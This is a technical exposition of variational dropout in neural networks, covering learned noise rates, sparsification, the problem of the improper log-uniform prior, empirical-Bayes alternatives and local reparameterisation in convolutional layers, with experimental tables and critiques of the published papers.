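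Kingma and colleagues required α ≤ 1 during training, which caps each weight's standard deviation at the magnitude of its mean. They did this because very large values of α were local optima, where the gradients were so noisy that training rarely escaped. The restriction also kept α inside the range of the cubic, but the Bayesian argument does not require it.

### The 2015 classification experiments

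Kingma and colleagues compared learned and fixed noise on two tasks. For MNIST they used a fully connected network with three hidden layers of varying width and averaged the error over five runs. The fixed-noise methods used dropout rates of 0.5 in the hidden layers and 0.2 at the input, following earlier recommendations. For CIFAR-10 they used a small network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers, also in several sizes.

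Variational dropout did as well as or better than fixed Gaussian noise and binary dropout in every condition. Its advantage was greatest in small networks, where standard dropout often caused severe underfitting. It learned much lower dropout rates in those networks than in large ones. The fixed rates did not change with network size, so we can't tell how much of the gain manually tuning them would have achieved.

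The best results came from correlated weight noise with the KL term divided by 3, which beat all the other dropout methods in the tested models. Kingma and colleagues suggest that dividing the KL term prevents underfitting, but it also means that q is no longer fitted to the posterior for the actual data. Maximising the expected log-likelihood minus a third of the KL term is the same as maximising three times the expected log-likelihood minus the full KL term. So q is fitted as if each training example had occurred three times, and it tends to be narrower than the data justify.

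The 2015 results appeared only as graphs, but Liu and colleagues repeated both comparisons and published numbers. The table shows test errors for the smallest and largest networks in each of their comparisons.

| Method | MNIST, 100 units per layer | MNIST, 1,060 units per layer | CIFAR-10, scale 1 | CIFAR-10, scale 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No dropout | 1.80% | 1.71% | 48.34% | 47.56% |
| Binary dropout | 1.69% | 1.63% | 45.55% | 42.69% |
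| Gaussian noise on inputs | 1.70% | 1.62% | 46.52% | 42.79% |
| Variational dropout | 1.69% | 1.63% | 44.12% | 42.60% |
| Hierarchical prior of Liu and colleagues | 1.56% | 1.45% | 39.50% | 38.52% |

On CIFAR-10, learning α reduced the error by 1.4 percentage points relative to binary dropout in the smaller network but by only 0.1 in the larger one, which agrees with the pattern seen in 2015. On MNIST it made no difference at either width. The method that Liu and colleagues proposed had the largest gains. The CIFAR-10 errors are far above the 12.6% that Srivastava and colleagues reached with binary dropout in a better network, so these experiments compare ways of regularising weak classifiers.

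### Large noise and vanishing weights

Molchanov, Ashukha and Vetrov (2017), in *Variational Dropout Sparsifies Deep Neural Networks*, removed the limit on α and gave each weight its own. To make the gradients less noisy, they replaced the multiplicative form w = θ(1 + √α · ε) by the additive form

w = θ + σε,

which removes the noise factor 1 + √α · ε from the gradient for θ. At α = 100, that factor has a standard deviation of 10. They also replaced the cubic by an approximation that is accurate to within 0.009 for every α:

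−KL ≈ k₁ · s(k₂ + k₃ log α) − 0.5 log(1 + 1/α) − k₁,

where s(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), k₁ = 0.63576, k₂ = 1.87320 and k₃ = 1.48695.

With these changes, α became very large for most of the weights. A larger α lowers the KL term, but a weight with a large θ and a large α would add a lot of noise to the predictions. Shrinking θ towards zero prevents this, provided the variance αθ² shrinks too. The weight then has no effect, so one can delete it.

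Linear regression with a single weight shows when this happens. Let ŵ be the ordinary least-squares estimate and suppose that the noise variance of the data is known. For a given α, the best mean is

θ = ŵ/(1 + α),

a special case of a formula that Molchanov and colleagues derive. At α = 100, the mean is about 1% of ŵ and the variance αθ² is about 1% of ŵ², so both tend to zero. Inserting this θ into the ELBO and maximising over α gives a simple rule. If ŵ is smaller than its own standard error, the best α is infinite and the weight vanishes. If ŵ is five standard errors from zero, the best α is about 0.05 and the weight keeps 96% of its size.

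Molchanov and colleagues deleted every network weight with log α above 3 (α above 20, or a binary dropout rate above 0.95). This usually did no harm, and the networks needed no further training. LeNet-5-Caffe, a small convolutional network for MNIST, kept one weight in 280, and its error was 0.75%, compared with 0.80% for the original. A larger convolutional network for CIFAR-10 kept one in 48, and its error stayed at 7.3%. The larger network had to start from trained weights, because training from a random start removed many weights before training could make them useful.

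They also trained networks on images with random labels, which a network can fit only by memorising them. Networks with binary dropout memorised the labels. Variational dropout deleted every weight, so the network made the same prediction for every image. When training started from a network that had already memorised the labels, variational dropout kept the weights, but the ELBO was lower than with every weight deleted.

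*The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks* (Gale, Elsen and Hooker, 2019) compared variational dropout with magnitude pruning, which removes the smallest weights, as ways of compressing much larger networks. On ResNet-50, a convolutional network for photographs, the two performed about equally at most levels of sparsity, and variational dropout did better when very few weights remained. On a translation network, magnitude pruning did better once 80% or more of the weights were gone, and it trained 1.65 times as fast. According to the survey *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (2021), the general conclusion of Gale and colleagues is that well-tuned magnitude pruning is probably the most practical method.

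A large α also does not give the posterior probability that a weight is unnecessary, because a Gaussian q gives zero probability to any exact value, including zero. *Neural Feature Governance* (2026) notes that the zeros are approximate and that there is no principled way to convert dropout rates into probabilities that a unit belongs in the network.

### Networks whose weights have zero mean

Hron and colleagues observe that the additive form is slightly more than the change of variables Molchanov and colleagues described, because it includes Gaussians with a mean of exactly zero and a positive variance, N(0, σ²). The multiplicative form has a variance of αθ², which is zero when θ is zero, so it can only approach such a distribution as α goes to infinity. The KL term is also lowest at these zero-mean Gaussians, whatever the value of σ.

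Neklyudov, Molchanov and colleagues (2018), in *Variance Networks*, found that when all the weights in a layer shared one α, it sometimes grew without apparent limit, to more than 10 million in some layers. The means shrank towards zero, but the variances αθ² settled at positive values, so the weights became pure noise with a learned spread.

Such a layer can still carry information because the variance of its pre-activations, Σ aᵢ²σᵢ², depends on the input, even though their mean is always zero. With weight variances of 4 and 0.01, the input (1, 0) gives a pre-activation standard deviation of 2, and the input (0, 1) gives 0.1. One draw from one unit does not reliably distinguish these inputs, but the typical size of the pre-activations across hundreds of units does, and the next layer can use that.

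Neklyudov and colleagues trained LeNet-5 on MNIST with five forms of q. They measured accuracy first with every weight set to its mean, the usual shortcut at test time, and then with predictions averaged over random draws of the weights.

| Form of q | ELBO | KL term | Accuracy with mean weights | Accuracy averaged over draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean fixed at zero | −4.0 | 0.0 | 11.3% | 99.4% |
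| One α per layer | −17.4 | 1.7 | 11.3% | 99.2% |
| One α per unit | −31.4 | 14.4 | 11.3% | 99.2% |
| One α per weight | −602.6 | 568.8 | 96.6% | 99.4% |
| Separate θ and σ per weight | −227.9 | 196.7 | 99.2% | 99.2% |

The most restricted q has the best ELBO and the most flexible ones have the worst. The flexible families could do at least as well, because learning θ and σ separately allows every θ to be zero, but training did not find that solution. Some weights got stuck at a low α, which the KL term penalises heavily. The sparse networks of Molchanov and colleagues are therefore poor local optima of their own objective, although Neklyudov and colleagues add that they can still be very useful.

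The accuracies averaged over draws are almost identical despite large differences in the ELBO. The ELBO is supposed to measure how well q approximates the posterior, but it could not be used to identify which of these networks would predict better. The move to zero-mean weights is not due solely to the log-uniform prior, since it also occurred with a Student's t prior, which can be normalised, and with a Gaussian prior whose variance is fitted to each weight.

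On CIFAR-10, a larger convolutional network went through the change between epochs 40 and 60. Its first fully connected layer and last three convolutional layers ended with zero-mean weights. Its accuracy was 93.4% when averaged over 20 draws, the same as with binary dropout, but 10.0% with mean weights, which is chance level for ten classes.

Deleting weights by their α would be just as damaging. Every weight in these layers has log α far above the cut-off of 3, so the rule that safely removed most of a sparse network would delete these layers entirely. A weight with a large α is dispensable only if its variance αθ² is also close to zero.

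## Is there a valid prior behind Gaussian dropout?

Kingma and colleagues chose the log-uniform prior, p(w) = C/|w|, because it makes the KL term independent of the mean weights. In 2017, Hron and colleagues objected that a neural network usually has no posterior under this prior, so q has nothing to approximate. Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani (2018), in *Variational Bayesian dropout*, extended the argument to the most obvious fixes. Several later methods use Gaussian priors instead, but these priors depend on the fitted weights, which raises other doubts.

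### Infinite probability near zero

A prior is improper if its total probability is infinite. An improper prior can still lead to a proper posterior. For example, if the prior on the mean of a Gaussian with known variance is flat over the whole number line, a single observation makes the posterior proper, because the likelihood falls off quickly in both directions.

The log-uniform prior gives every tenfold range of weight sizes the same probability, so any interval around zero, however narrow, contains infinite prior probability. The likelihood could offset this only if it fell to zero at w = 0. It normally doesn't in a neural network, because a network with one connection removed still gives the data some probability.

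The proof takes one step. Hold the other weights fixed and let L > 0 be the likelihood at w = 0. If the likelihood is continuous there, it stays above L/2 for all |w| smaller than some δ. The integral over w that enters p(D) is then at least

∫ (L/2) · C/|w| dw from −δ to δ = ∞,

and integrating over the other weights cannot make it finite. Bayes' rule divides by p(D), so no posterior results. The conditions hold for networks with ReLU or sigmoid units and the usual likelihoods for regression and classification.

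Hron and colleagues illustrate this with a logistic regression that has a single weight and gives label 1 a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−xw)). Suppose the only observation is x = 1 with label 1. At w = 0 the likelihood is 1/2, so the posterior has infinite mass near zero. It also has infinite mass in the right-hand tail, because the likelihood is at least 1/(1 + e^(−k)) for w above any positive k, and the integral of the prior C/w from k to infinity diverges.

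A second observation at x = 1, with label 0, removes the infinity in the tail, since the likelihood then falls to zero for large weights of either sign. But it only lowers the likelihood at w = 0 from 1/2 to 1/4. After N observations that likelihood is 2^(−N), which is still positive, so more data never removes the infinity at zero.

The posterior mean is then undefined, and the posterior density is unbounded at zero, so the "most probable" weight is zero whatever the data. Variational inference also loses its justification, because the ELBO and the divergence from q to the posterior should add up to log p(D), which is now infinite. A higher ELBO therefore no longer shows that q is closer to the posterior.

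### Truncated and floating-point priors

An obvious repair is to truncate the log-uniform prior. *Structured Bayesian Pruning via Log-Normal Multiplicative Noise* (Neklyudov et al., 2017) does this with a prior that is flat over log|w| between a lower and an upper limit and zero elsewhere. The paper uses a log-normal q, and under the untruncated prior the best such q has infinite spread and does not depend on the data.

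Truncating the prior makes the posterior proper, but Hron and colleagues show that the posterior can then depend almost entirely on the limits. In the logistic example, the likelihoods of w and −w sum to 1, so the single observation gives information about the sign of the weight but not its size. If |w| may lie between 10⁻⁸ and 10, the posterior mean is 0.42. Raising the upper limit to 1,000 changes it to 39, and lowering the lower limit to 10⁻¹⁰⁰ instead changes it to 0.04. Depending on how fast each limit is widened, the mean can converge to zero, any positive number or infinity, so there is no limiting posterior for a wide truncated prior to approximate.

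Kingma and colleagues motivated the log-uniform prior partly by the floating-point formats computers use, which space numbers roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale. These formats also have a smallest and a largest size, and using those as the prior's limits gives a posterior mean of about 3,150 in half precision (16 bits) and about 2 × 10³⁶ in single precision (32 bits). The choice of number format should not have that effect on an inference from data.

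A single observation is an extreme case, however. If there are 100 observations at x = 1 and 80 of them have label 1, then with single-precision limits only about two millionths of the posterior lies near zero, and the rest surrounds the sensible value of 1.39. The limits matter for weights that the data barely determine, and a large network can have many such weights.

Truncating the prior also makes the KL divergence infinite unless one truncates q as well, because a Gaussian q puts some probability outside the limits, where the truncated prior has none.

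### A penalty instead of a prior

Variational dropout still trains well because its objective never uses the infinite integral. The KL term contains the average of log|w| under q, which is finite for a Gaussian. It also contains −log C, which grows without bound as the limits of a truncated prior widen, but this constant is the same for every q and so does not affect training.

Hron and colleagues therefore propose reading the objective as penalised maximum likelihood. On this reading, θ and α are ordinary parameters of a noisy network, and training maximises the expected log-likelihood minus a penalty that favours small means and large variances. They compare this approach to the lasso, a regression method that penalises the absolute size of the coefficients and needs no posterior to justify it.

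If the KL term is treated as a penalty, it can have any weight. Kingma and colleagues divided it by 3 in their best-performing version, which is hard to justify by Bayes' rule but is an ordinary tuning choice for a penalty. However, the spread of q then no longer has its usual meaning as uncertainty about the weights. The account of α as a limit on the number of significant digits also fails, because it relies on the same prior.

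A better-behaved prior on the weights would not solve a separate problem with correlated weight noise. Any prior with a density gives zero probability to the few directions that its q can reach, so the KL divergence is infinite or undefined. A prior on the scale factors alone avoids this but leaves θ unpenalised, which Hron and colleagues warn could lead to significant overfitting.

### Gaussian priors that follow the weights

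Replacing the log-uniform prior by a zero-mean Gaussian makes the KL term finite. Let the prior variance be sθ², a multiple s of the squared mean weight. The KL divergence from a Gaussian with mean m and variance v to one with mean 0 and variance v₀ is

½[(v + m²)/v₀ + log(v₀/v) − 1].

Substituting m = θ, v = αθ² and v₀ = sθ² cancels θ everywhere:

KL = ½[(α + 1)/s + log s − log α − 1].

So any prior of this form has the property for which Kingma and colleagues chose the log-uniform prior. The derivative with respect to s is zero at s = 1 + α, which gives the smallest penalty,

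KL = ½ log(1 + 1/α).

This penalty is close to the one from the log-uniform prior. It is 0.80 instead of 1.2 at α = 0.25, and 0.35 instead of 0.43 at α = 1.

The hierarchical prior of Liu and colleagues leads to the same formula. It gives the prior variance γ of each weight a uniform prior over a wide interval. They describe this prior as proper and the inference as well-posed, in contrast to the infinite KL divergence of the log-uniform prior. The hierarchical prior is proper, but their q puts all its probability for γ on a single value. A uniform density gives any single value zero probability, so the divergence for γ is also infinite. Liu and colleagues treat it as a constant and drop it, much as users of the log-uniform prior drop −log C. The divergence for w remains finite once γ has been chosen.

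The chosen γ is (1 + α)θ², so this prior depends on the data through the fitted mean, which a strict prior would not do. Choosing a prior this way is called empirical Bayes, and *Variational Dropout via Empirical Bayes* (Kharitonov, Molchanov and Vetrov, 2018) derives the same penalty explicitly on that basis. The paper starts from automatic relevance determination, an older method that gives each weight its own prior variance and picks the variances that make the data most probable. For any fixed choice of variances, both the prior and the posterior are proper.

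Changing the prior made little difference in the experiments. On MNIST, the network had an error of 0.76% and kept one weight in 132 with the empirical-Bayes penalty, compared with 0.81% and one in 136 with the log-uniform penalty. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 7.75% and one in 34, compared with 8.08% and one in 38. These differences in error are about as large as the variation between random seeds. The sparsity of variational dropout therefore does not depend on an improper prior. The tests set every weight to its mean, so they provide no evidence about uncertainty estimates.

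Kharitonov and colleagues also show that the log-uniform prior is a limit of Student's t priors, which are proper. This doesn't make it a valid prior, because it is also the limit of the truncated priors, whose posteriors do not converge.

Empirical Bayes is least controversial when many weights share one prior variance. Here each weight has its own prior variance, so the prior can fit chance variation in training. *Structured Dropout Variational Inference for Bayesian Neural Networks* reports an earlier claim that empirical Bayes in mean-field networks slows convergence, introduces strange local minima and leads to miscalibrated predictions, but adds that the question needs more comprehensive study.

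This can go wrong, for example, with the weight attached to an always-black pixel. Under a fixed prior N(0, 1), the best q for this weight has a standard deviation of 1. With a prior variance of sθ², a mean of 0.01 with a standard deviation of 0.01 has the same penalty as a mean of 10 with a standard deviation of 10, so the objective does not determine the absolute uncertainty about the weight. The log-uniform prior has the same defect.

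### How recent methods set the prior

*BARNN* (Coscia, Welling and colleagues, 2025) adapted variational dropout to autoregressive models, which predict a sequence one step at a time. A small extra network computes a factor c for each layer from the earlier steps. Each weight is then cθ(1 + ε), with ε drawn from N(0, 1), so α is fixed at 1 and c scales both the mean and the standard deviation.

The BARNN prior is the average of q over the training sequences, approximated by a Gaussian with mean βθ and variance γ²θ², where β is the mean of c and γ its root mean square. The KL divergence per weight,

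½[((c − β)/γ)² + (c/γ)² − 1 − 2 log(c/γ)],

again does not contain θ. If c is the same for every sequence, then c = β = γ and the divergence is zero. This prior penalises differences in noise between inputs, but not the general level of noise.

On synthetic time series made of sine waves, the same model had a negative log-likelihood of −0.166 with the BARNN prior and −0.092 with the log-uniform prior. These values can be negative for continuous outputs because a probability density can exceed 1. The calibration errors were practically equal, at 0.049 and 0.050. For regression, this error compares predicted quantiles with how often the outcomes fall below them.

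The same study also simulated three physical equations over 320 steps. The table gives the calibration errors.

| Method | Burgers | Kuramoto–Sivashinsky | Korteweg–de Vries |
|---|---|---|---|
| BARNN | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Dropout with a fixed rate | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Empirical-Bayes variational dropout | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.19 |

The method of Kharitonov and colleagues did worse than ordinary dropout on all three equations, though the results for Burgers varied a lot between runs. Coscia and colleagues found that prediction errors were similar across models and that the poor likelihoods came from underestimated variance. A proper prior for each choice of variances evidently does not guarantee good uncertainty estimates. BARNN's advantage may come as much from its input-dependent noise as from its prior, since BARNN changes both.

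Variational Adaptive Dropout also predicts the noise from the input, but it predicts α itself. *BLIPs* (Coscia, de Haan and Welling, 2025) used it for networks that model the forces between atoms. The prior is N(0, sθ²) with s = p/(1 − p), where the experimenter chooses the dropout rate p. By the general formula, the penalty is smallest at α = s, so it moves α towards s whether α is too high or too low. Under the log-uniform prior, the penalty always falls as the noise increases.

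On simulated systems of interacting particles, this method had a better negative log-likelihood than an ensemble of separately trained networks for one type of graph network (−9.0 against −3.9), but a worse one for another (−12.5 against −16.2). It beat dropout with fixed rates of 0.2 and 0.5 for both types.

*Flowing with Confidence* applies the same kind of prior to generators that turn random noise into a sample through many small steps. Its confidence score summarises the variance of the network's output along those steps. The paper tested whether the score could identify a minority class, such as faulty samples, using the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC). Random guessing gives an AUPRC equal to that class's share of the samples. On a two-dimensional toy problem, the best score computed without labels had an AUPRC of 0.55, compared with 0.06 for guessing. That matched an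 ensemble of five networks with a fifth of the computation for sampling. On generated digits, the best such score had an AUPRC of 0.04, the same as guessing. A classifier trained on the variances with labelled examples raised this to 0.09, below the ensemble's 0.11.

*Neural Variational Dropout Processes* deals with learning a new task from a few examples. A network shared across tasks predicts dropout rates from those examples, and the prior is the same kind of distribution with rates predicted from all of the task's training data. The KL term penalises the gap between the two sets of rates, and θ again cancels. The prior uses more data than the posterior, which reverses their usual roles. It serves as a target that trains the network to predict, from a few examples, the rates it would predict from the full training data. The experiments covered regression, image completion and classification,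 and the paper reports strong log-likelihoods and no collapse to a deterministic network. Log-likelihood also depends on accuracy, so this result doesn't isolate the quality of the uncertainty estimates.

### What a learned noise variance means

The choice of prior matters most when α is learned. In the earlier single-weight regression, the best mean is ŵ/(1 + α), where ŵ is the least-squares estimate. With a flat prior on the weight, the exact posterior variance is the squared standard error. Dividing this by ŵ² gives a relative variance that can be compared with α. The table shows the α that maximises the ELBO under three priors.

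| Prior | ŵ five standard errors from zero | ŵ half a standard error from zero |
|---|---|---|
| Log-uniform | 0.05 | infinite |
| Gaussian with variance (1 + α)θ² | 0.04 | infinite |
| Gaussian with variance 0.25θ² | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| Relative variance of the exact posterior, flat prior | 0.04 | 4 |

When the data determine a weight well, α is close to the exact relative variance under every prior, but otherwise it mostly reflects the form of the penalty. We therefore can't use a large α to measure uncertainty about a weight, or treat a moderate α as evidence that the weight is well known.

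The objection matters much less for Gaussian dropout with a fixed α, because its computation uses no prior. The low error rates that Srivastava and colleagues measured do not depend on whether a posterior exists. Local reparameterisation is also unaffected, because it requires only that the weights be independent and Gaussian under q. BARNN and Variational Adaptive Dropout both use it with other priors.

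One can also keep the same q and give it a proper prior fixed in advance, such as N(0, 1) for every weight. The posterior then exists, and the ELBO is a genuine lower bound on log p(D). The KL term becomes

½[(1 + α)θ² − log(αθ²) − 1],

which depends on θ. It penalises large mean weights, and it also penalises very small ones, because their spread shrinks with them. Ordinary dropout training has neither penalty, so a network trained with this objective is a valid variational approximation but no longer equivalent to plain Gaussian dropout.

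## How is the method applied to a convolutional layer?

Shridhar, Laumann and Liwicki (2018), in *Uncertainty Estimations by Softplus normalization in Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks*, gave convolutional filters the same approximate posterior as Gaussian dropout, N(μ, αμ²), where μ is the mean weight. In the longer *A Comprehensive guide to Bayesian Convolutional Neural Network with Variational Inference* (Shridhar, Laumann and Liwicki, 2018), they chose a fixed Gaussian prior centred on zero, so the posterior exists. They sampled each layer's pre-activations instead of its filters, using one convolution to compute the means and another for the variances.

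They presented the two convolutions as a new idea, but the same formulas had appeared in 2017, both in a paper by Molchanov and colleagues and in Louizos and Welling's *Multiplicative Normalizing Flows for Variational Bayesian Neural Networks*. Louizos and Welling's version also multiplies the mean filters by random factors to make q more flexible, and it reduces to the same procedure if every factor is 1.

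### One convolution for the means and one for the variances

With independent Gaussian weights, the pre-activation at each position has mean Σ aᵢμᵢ and variance Σ aᵢ²αμᵢ², as in a fully connected layer. The same μ and αμ² apply at every position. Sliding μ across the input therefore gives all the means, and sliding αμ² across the squared input gives all the variances:

b = A * μ + ζ ⊙ √(A² * αμ²).

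Here A is the layer's input, * is convolution, and ⊙ is entry-by-entry multiplication. The squares and the square root also apply entry by entry, and ζ contains a separate draw from N(0, 1) for each pre-activation.

For example, suppose a one-dimensional image has the values 1, 2 and 0, a filter has mean weights 0.5 and −0.25, and α = 0.25. The filter fits at two positions. Over the pixels 1 and 2, the pre-activation has a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.125, as in the earlier fully connected example. Over the pixels 2 and 0, convolving the pixels with the mean weights gives a mean of 2 · 0.5 + 0 · (−0.25) = 1, and convolving the squared pixels with the weight variances gives a variance of 4 · 0.0625 + 0 · 0.0156 = 0.25. Noise draws of 1 and −1, multiplied by the standard deviations and added to the means, give pre-activations of 0 + 0.35 = 0.35 and 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

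Each of these pre-activations has the correct distribution on its own, but the two are correlated because both depend on the same random weights. Drawing their noise separately omits this correlation, so the method is only an approximation in a convolutional layer.

### The algorithm

Suppose a minibatch has M images of height H and width W, each with C channels, and the layer has D filters of height h and width w. The input A is a tensor (a multi-dimensional array) of shape M × C × H × W. The layer learns the mean filters μ and the parameters ρ that determine the variances, both of shape D × C × h × w, as well as D biases. If the layer pads the image with P zeros on each side and moves the filter s pixels at a time, the output height is H′ = (H + 2P − h)/s + 1, rounded down. The same formula gives the output width W′, with W and w in place of H and h.

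1. Compute the filter variances σ² from ρ. Shape: D × C × h × w.
2. Convolve A with μ and add the biases to get the means γ. Shape: M × D × H′ × W′.
3. Square A and convolve it with σ², using the same padding and stride, to get the variances δ. Shape: M × D × H′ × W′.
4. Draw ζ from N(0, 1). Shape: M × D × H′ × W′.
5. Return b = γ + √δ ⊙ ζ.
6. Add up the KL divergence of all D × C × h × w weights and include it in the loss.

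Step 1 is needed because gradient descent could otherwise push a variance below zero. In their guide, Shridhar and colleagues set σ = softplus(ρ), where softplus(x) = log(1 + eˣ) is smooth and always positive. Learning log α, as in their other paper, or log σ², as Molchanov and colleagues did, also prevents negative variances.

Shridhar and colleagues also replaced ReLU with softplus as the nonlinearity between layers, and gave the same reason, that the variance must never become zero. But softplus acts on b after the layer has added the noise, so it doesn't keep α or σ positive. It does prevent a different problem. The inputs under a filter are often all zero after a ReLU and in the black background of a digit. δ is then zero too, and the derivative of √δ is infinite, which can lead to undefined gradients. Adding a tiny constant such as 10⁻⁸ to δ solves this for any nonlinear function.

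An ordinary bias changes only γ. If the bias has a Gaussian distribution of its own, one adds its mean to γ and its variance to δ.

Padding zeros add nothing to the mean or variance of a pre-activation, so pre-activations near the edge have less noise. At the corner of an image, a 3 × 3 filter may cover four real inputs and five zeros. If the real inputs have the same magnitude and the weights have the same variance, the standard deviation there is √(4/9), or two thirds, of its value in the middle of the image. Sampling the filter itself would give the same reduction.

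Each weight contributes one KL term, no matter how many positions use it. *Variational Nested Dropout* (2021), which uses the same convolutional formulas, sums the KL terms over filter height, filter width, input channels and filters, but not over positions. Counting each term once per position on a 32 × 32 feature map would make the penalty 1,024 times too large. For a Gaussian prior centred on zero, each term follows the earlier KL formula for two Gaussians.

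Louizos and Welling print that formula for a prior variance of 1 but label it −KL when it is +KL. A training objective that uses it as printed will reward distance from the prior instead of penalising it.

The guide's objective instead estimates the divergence by evaluating log q(w) − log p(w) at randomly drawn weights. Local reparameterisation doesn't draw weights, so the exact formula for the divergence is the natural choice.

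Multiplying the minibatch log-likelihood by N/M means that the full KL term enters every training step. Shridhar and colleagues list a different scheme in their settings, taken from earlier work, in which the i-th of the B minibatches in an epoch gets a share 2^(B−i)/(2^B − 1) of the KL term. The shares add up to 1, but the first minibatch gets half of the penalty, the second gets a quarter, and all those after the tenth together get only 0.1%. With batches of 128 images, an epoch on CIFAR-10 has about 390 minibatches, so nearly all training steps have practically no KL penalty.

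### Why two convolutions are practical

Drawing a separate filter for each image would avoid the noisy gradients that come from sharing one sample, but Kingma and colleagues point out that optimised convolution libraries could not do this. Newer libraries can, using grouped convolutions, which apply different filters to different groups of channels. However, these often use the hardware less efficiently than one large convolution.

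Local reparameterisation avoids the difficulty because μ and σ² are the same for every image. Both convolutions are therefore standard operations on the whole minibatch, and only the noise differs between images.

In a fully connected layer, the method also needs far fewer random numbers than separate weight samples do. According to Wen and colleagues, separate samples are resource-intensive because networks typically have many more weights than units. A convolutional layer, however, can have more pre-activations than weights. For example, a layer with 3 × 3 filters, 64 input channels and 64 output channels has 3 · 3 · 64 · 64 = 36,864 weights. On 32 × 32 feature maps, with padding to preserve their size, it has 64 · 32 · 32 = 65,536 pre-activations per image. The table compares the resources needed for one forward pass through this layer with a minibatch of 128 images.

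| Method | Random numbers | Multiplications in convolutions |
|---|---|---|
| One filter sample for the minibatch | 36,864 | 4.8 billion |
| Separate filter sample for each image | 4.7 million | 4.8 billion |
| Two convolutions with noise on pre-activations | 8.4 million | 9.7 billion |

Each pre-activation is a sum of 3 · 3 · 64 = 576 products, so one convolution takes about 38 million multiplications per image, and two take 75 million. The squares, the square roots and the scaling of the noise add less than 1%. In this layer, local reparameterisation does twice as much arithmetic as separate filters would and draws more random numbers. Its advantage is that it uses ordinary batched convolutions.

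The ratio of random numbers to weights is H′W′/(hwC), the number of positions divided by the number of inputs to each pre-activation. It is highest in the first layers, where the feature maps are large and have few channels. The next table applies this formula to the VGG network that Shridhar and colleagues used, which has 13 convolutional layers with 3 × 3 filters.

| Layer | Weights | Pre-activations per image |
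|---|---|---|
| 3 to 64 channels, 32 × 32 | 1,728 | 65,536 |
| 64 to 64 channels, 32 × 32 | 36,864 | 65,536 |
| 128 to 128 channels, 16 × 16 | 147,456 | 32,768 |
| 256 to 256 channels, 8 × 8 | 589,824 | 16,384 |
| 512 to 512 channels, 2 × 2 | 2,359,296 | 2,048 |
| All 13 convolutional layers | 14,710,464 | 276,480 |

Sampling a filter set for each image takes fewer random numbers than sampling pre-activations only in the first two layers, which have more pre-activations than weights. Over the whole network, sampling pre-activations takes about 53 times fewer random numbers, so sampling filters doesn't take fewer in every convolutional network.

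The ratio of pre-activations to weights can be much larger in three dimensions. *Bayesian deep learning for cosmic volumes with modified gravity* (2023) applies the two-convolution method to simulated cubes of the universe. One layer takes a single-channel cube of 128 × 128 × 128 points and produces 16 channels of 64 × 64 × 64, or about 4.2 million pre-activations per cube. With 3 × 3 × 3 filters, such a layer would have 432 weights.

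The extra memory also comes mainly from the feature maps. Learning μ and ρ doubles the number of parameters, but in the 64-channel example this adds only 0.15 MB at 32-bit precision. To compute gradients, the software may have to store the squared inputs, the standard deviations √δ and the noise ζ. Each takes 34 MB for 128 images, so together they add about 100 MB for this layer.

Molchanov and colleagues report that forward and backward passes took twice as long as in an ordinary layer. Shridhar and colleagues give the training time as 2 × (number of noise samples) × (ordinary training time), and attribute the factor of 2 to the doubled number of parameters. The second convolution is a better explanation, since the extra parameters add little work. By their formula, training with the 10 to 25 samples they used would take 20 to 50 times as long as ordinary training. They also state that prediction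 takes no longer than in an ordinary network, which can only hold if the network makes one pass with its mean weights instead of averaging over 25 noisy passes.

Kingma and colleagues measured their 220-fold speed-up over separate weight samples in a fully connected network, so it does not show how much time the method saves in a convolutional one. Ritter and Karaletsos's library TyXe lets the user choose local reparameterisation or flipout separately from the network's design, which makes the two easy to compare because switching between them doesn't require new layers.

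### One objective for means and variances

Shridhar and colleagues write that in the first of the two convolutions they optimise towards a single value for each weight, which they interpret as the mean, and that in the second they learn the variance. Joshaghani, Davari and colleagues (2022) repeat this account in *Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks for Limited Data Hyperspectral Remote Sensing Image Classification*. The account is easy to misread because, taken literally, it means that one trains an ordinary network first and fits the variances afterwards.

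Both convolutions run in the same forward pass, and one loss trains all the parameters. Shridhar and colleagues state elsewhere in their guide that they take the gradient of the combined loss with respect to both μ and ρ. Molchanov and colleagues likewise optimised the means and log σ² together.

The formula for b also shows why the two cannot be separated. If the variance is αμ², the derivative of a pre-activation with respect to one mean weight is

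∂b/∂μᵢ = aᵢ + ζ · αaᵢ²μᵢ/√δ.

The first term comes from the convolution for the means and the second from the convolution for the variances. For the first weight at the first position in the one-dimensional example, with ζ = 1, the terms are 1 and 0.35, so the update for a mean weight depends on both convolutions. If the layer learns σ separately, the second term disappears, but the gradient for μ still depends on the variances because the loss depends on the noisy b.

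Training in two stages would also give different means. In the earlier regression with one weight and a log-uniform prior, ordinary training gives the least-squares estimate ŵ, but the best mean under noise is ŵ/(1 + α), which is half as large at α = 1. For the same reason, the learned mean is generally not the most probable weight under the posterior, although Shridhar and colleagues describe it that way.

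### Accuracy in the 2018 experiments

Shridhar and colleagues compared Bayesian and ordinary versions of LeNet-5, AlexNet and VGG, which have two, five and 13 convolutional layers respectively. They used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. CIFAR-100 contains small photographs in 100 classes, with 500 training images per class. The table gives the validation accuracies.

| Network | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
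|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, Bayesian | 98% | 69% | 31% |
| LeNet-5, ordinary | 98% | 68% | 33% |
| AlexNet, Bayesian | 99% | 73% | 36% |
| AlexNet, ordinary | 99% | 73% | 38% |
| VGG, Bayesian | 99% | 86% | 45% |
| VGG, ordinary | 99% | 85% | 48% |

The two versions perform almost equally on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The one-point advantages on CIFAR-10 mean little, especially since another table in the same paper lists the Bayesian VGG at 85% instead of 86%.

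On CIFAR-100, the Bayesian version is two or three points behind in all three networks. With 10,000 validation images, the standard error of the difference between two accuracies is about 0.7 points, so the choice of images alone is unlikely to explain the gaps. Variation between training runs might explain part of them, but the paper gives only one figure per network. Shridhar and colleagues call the accuracies comparable, which is fair for the first two datasets but understates a small, consistent loss on the hardest one.

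These results were modest even at the time, since a similar network by Molchanov and colleagues reached 92.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The comparison therefore shows that the two-convolution method can train networks of this size without much loss of accuracy, but it does not show how the method would affect a well-tuned network.

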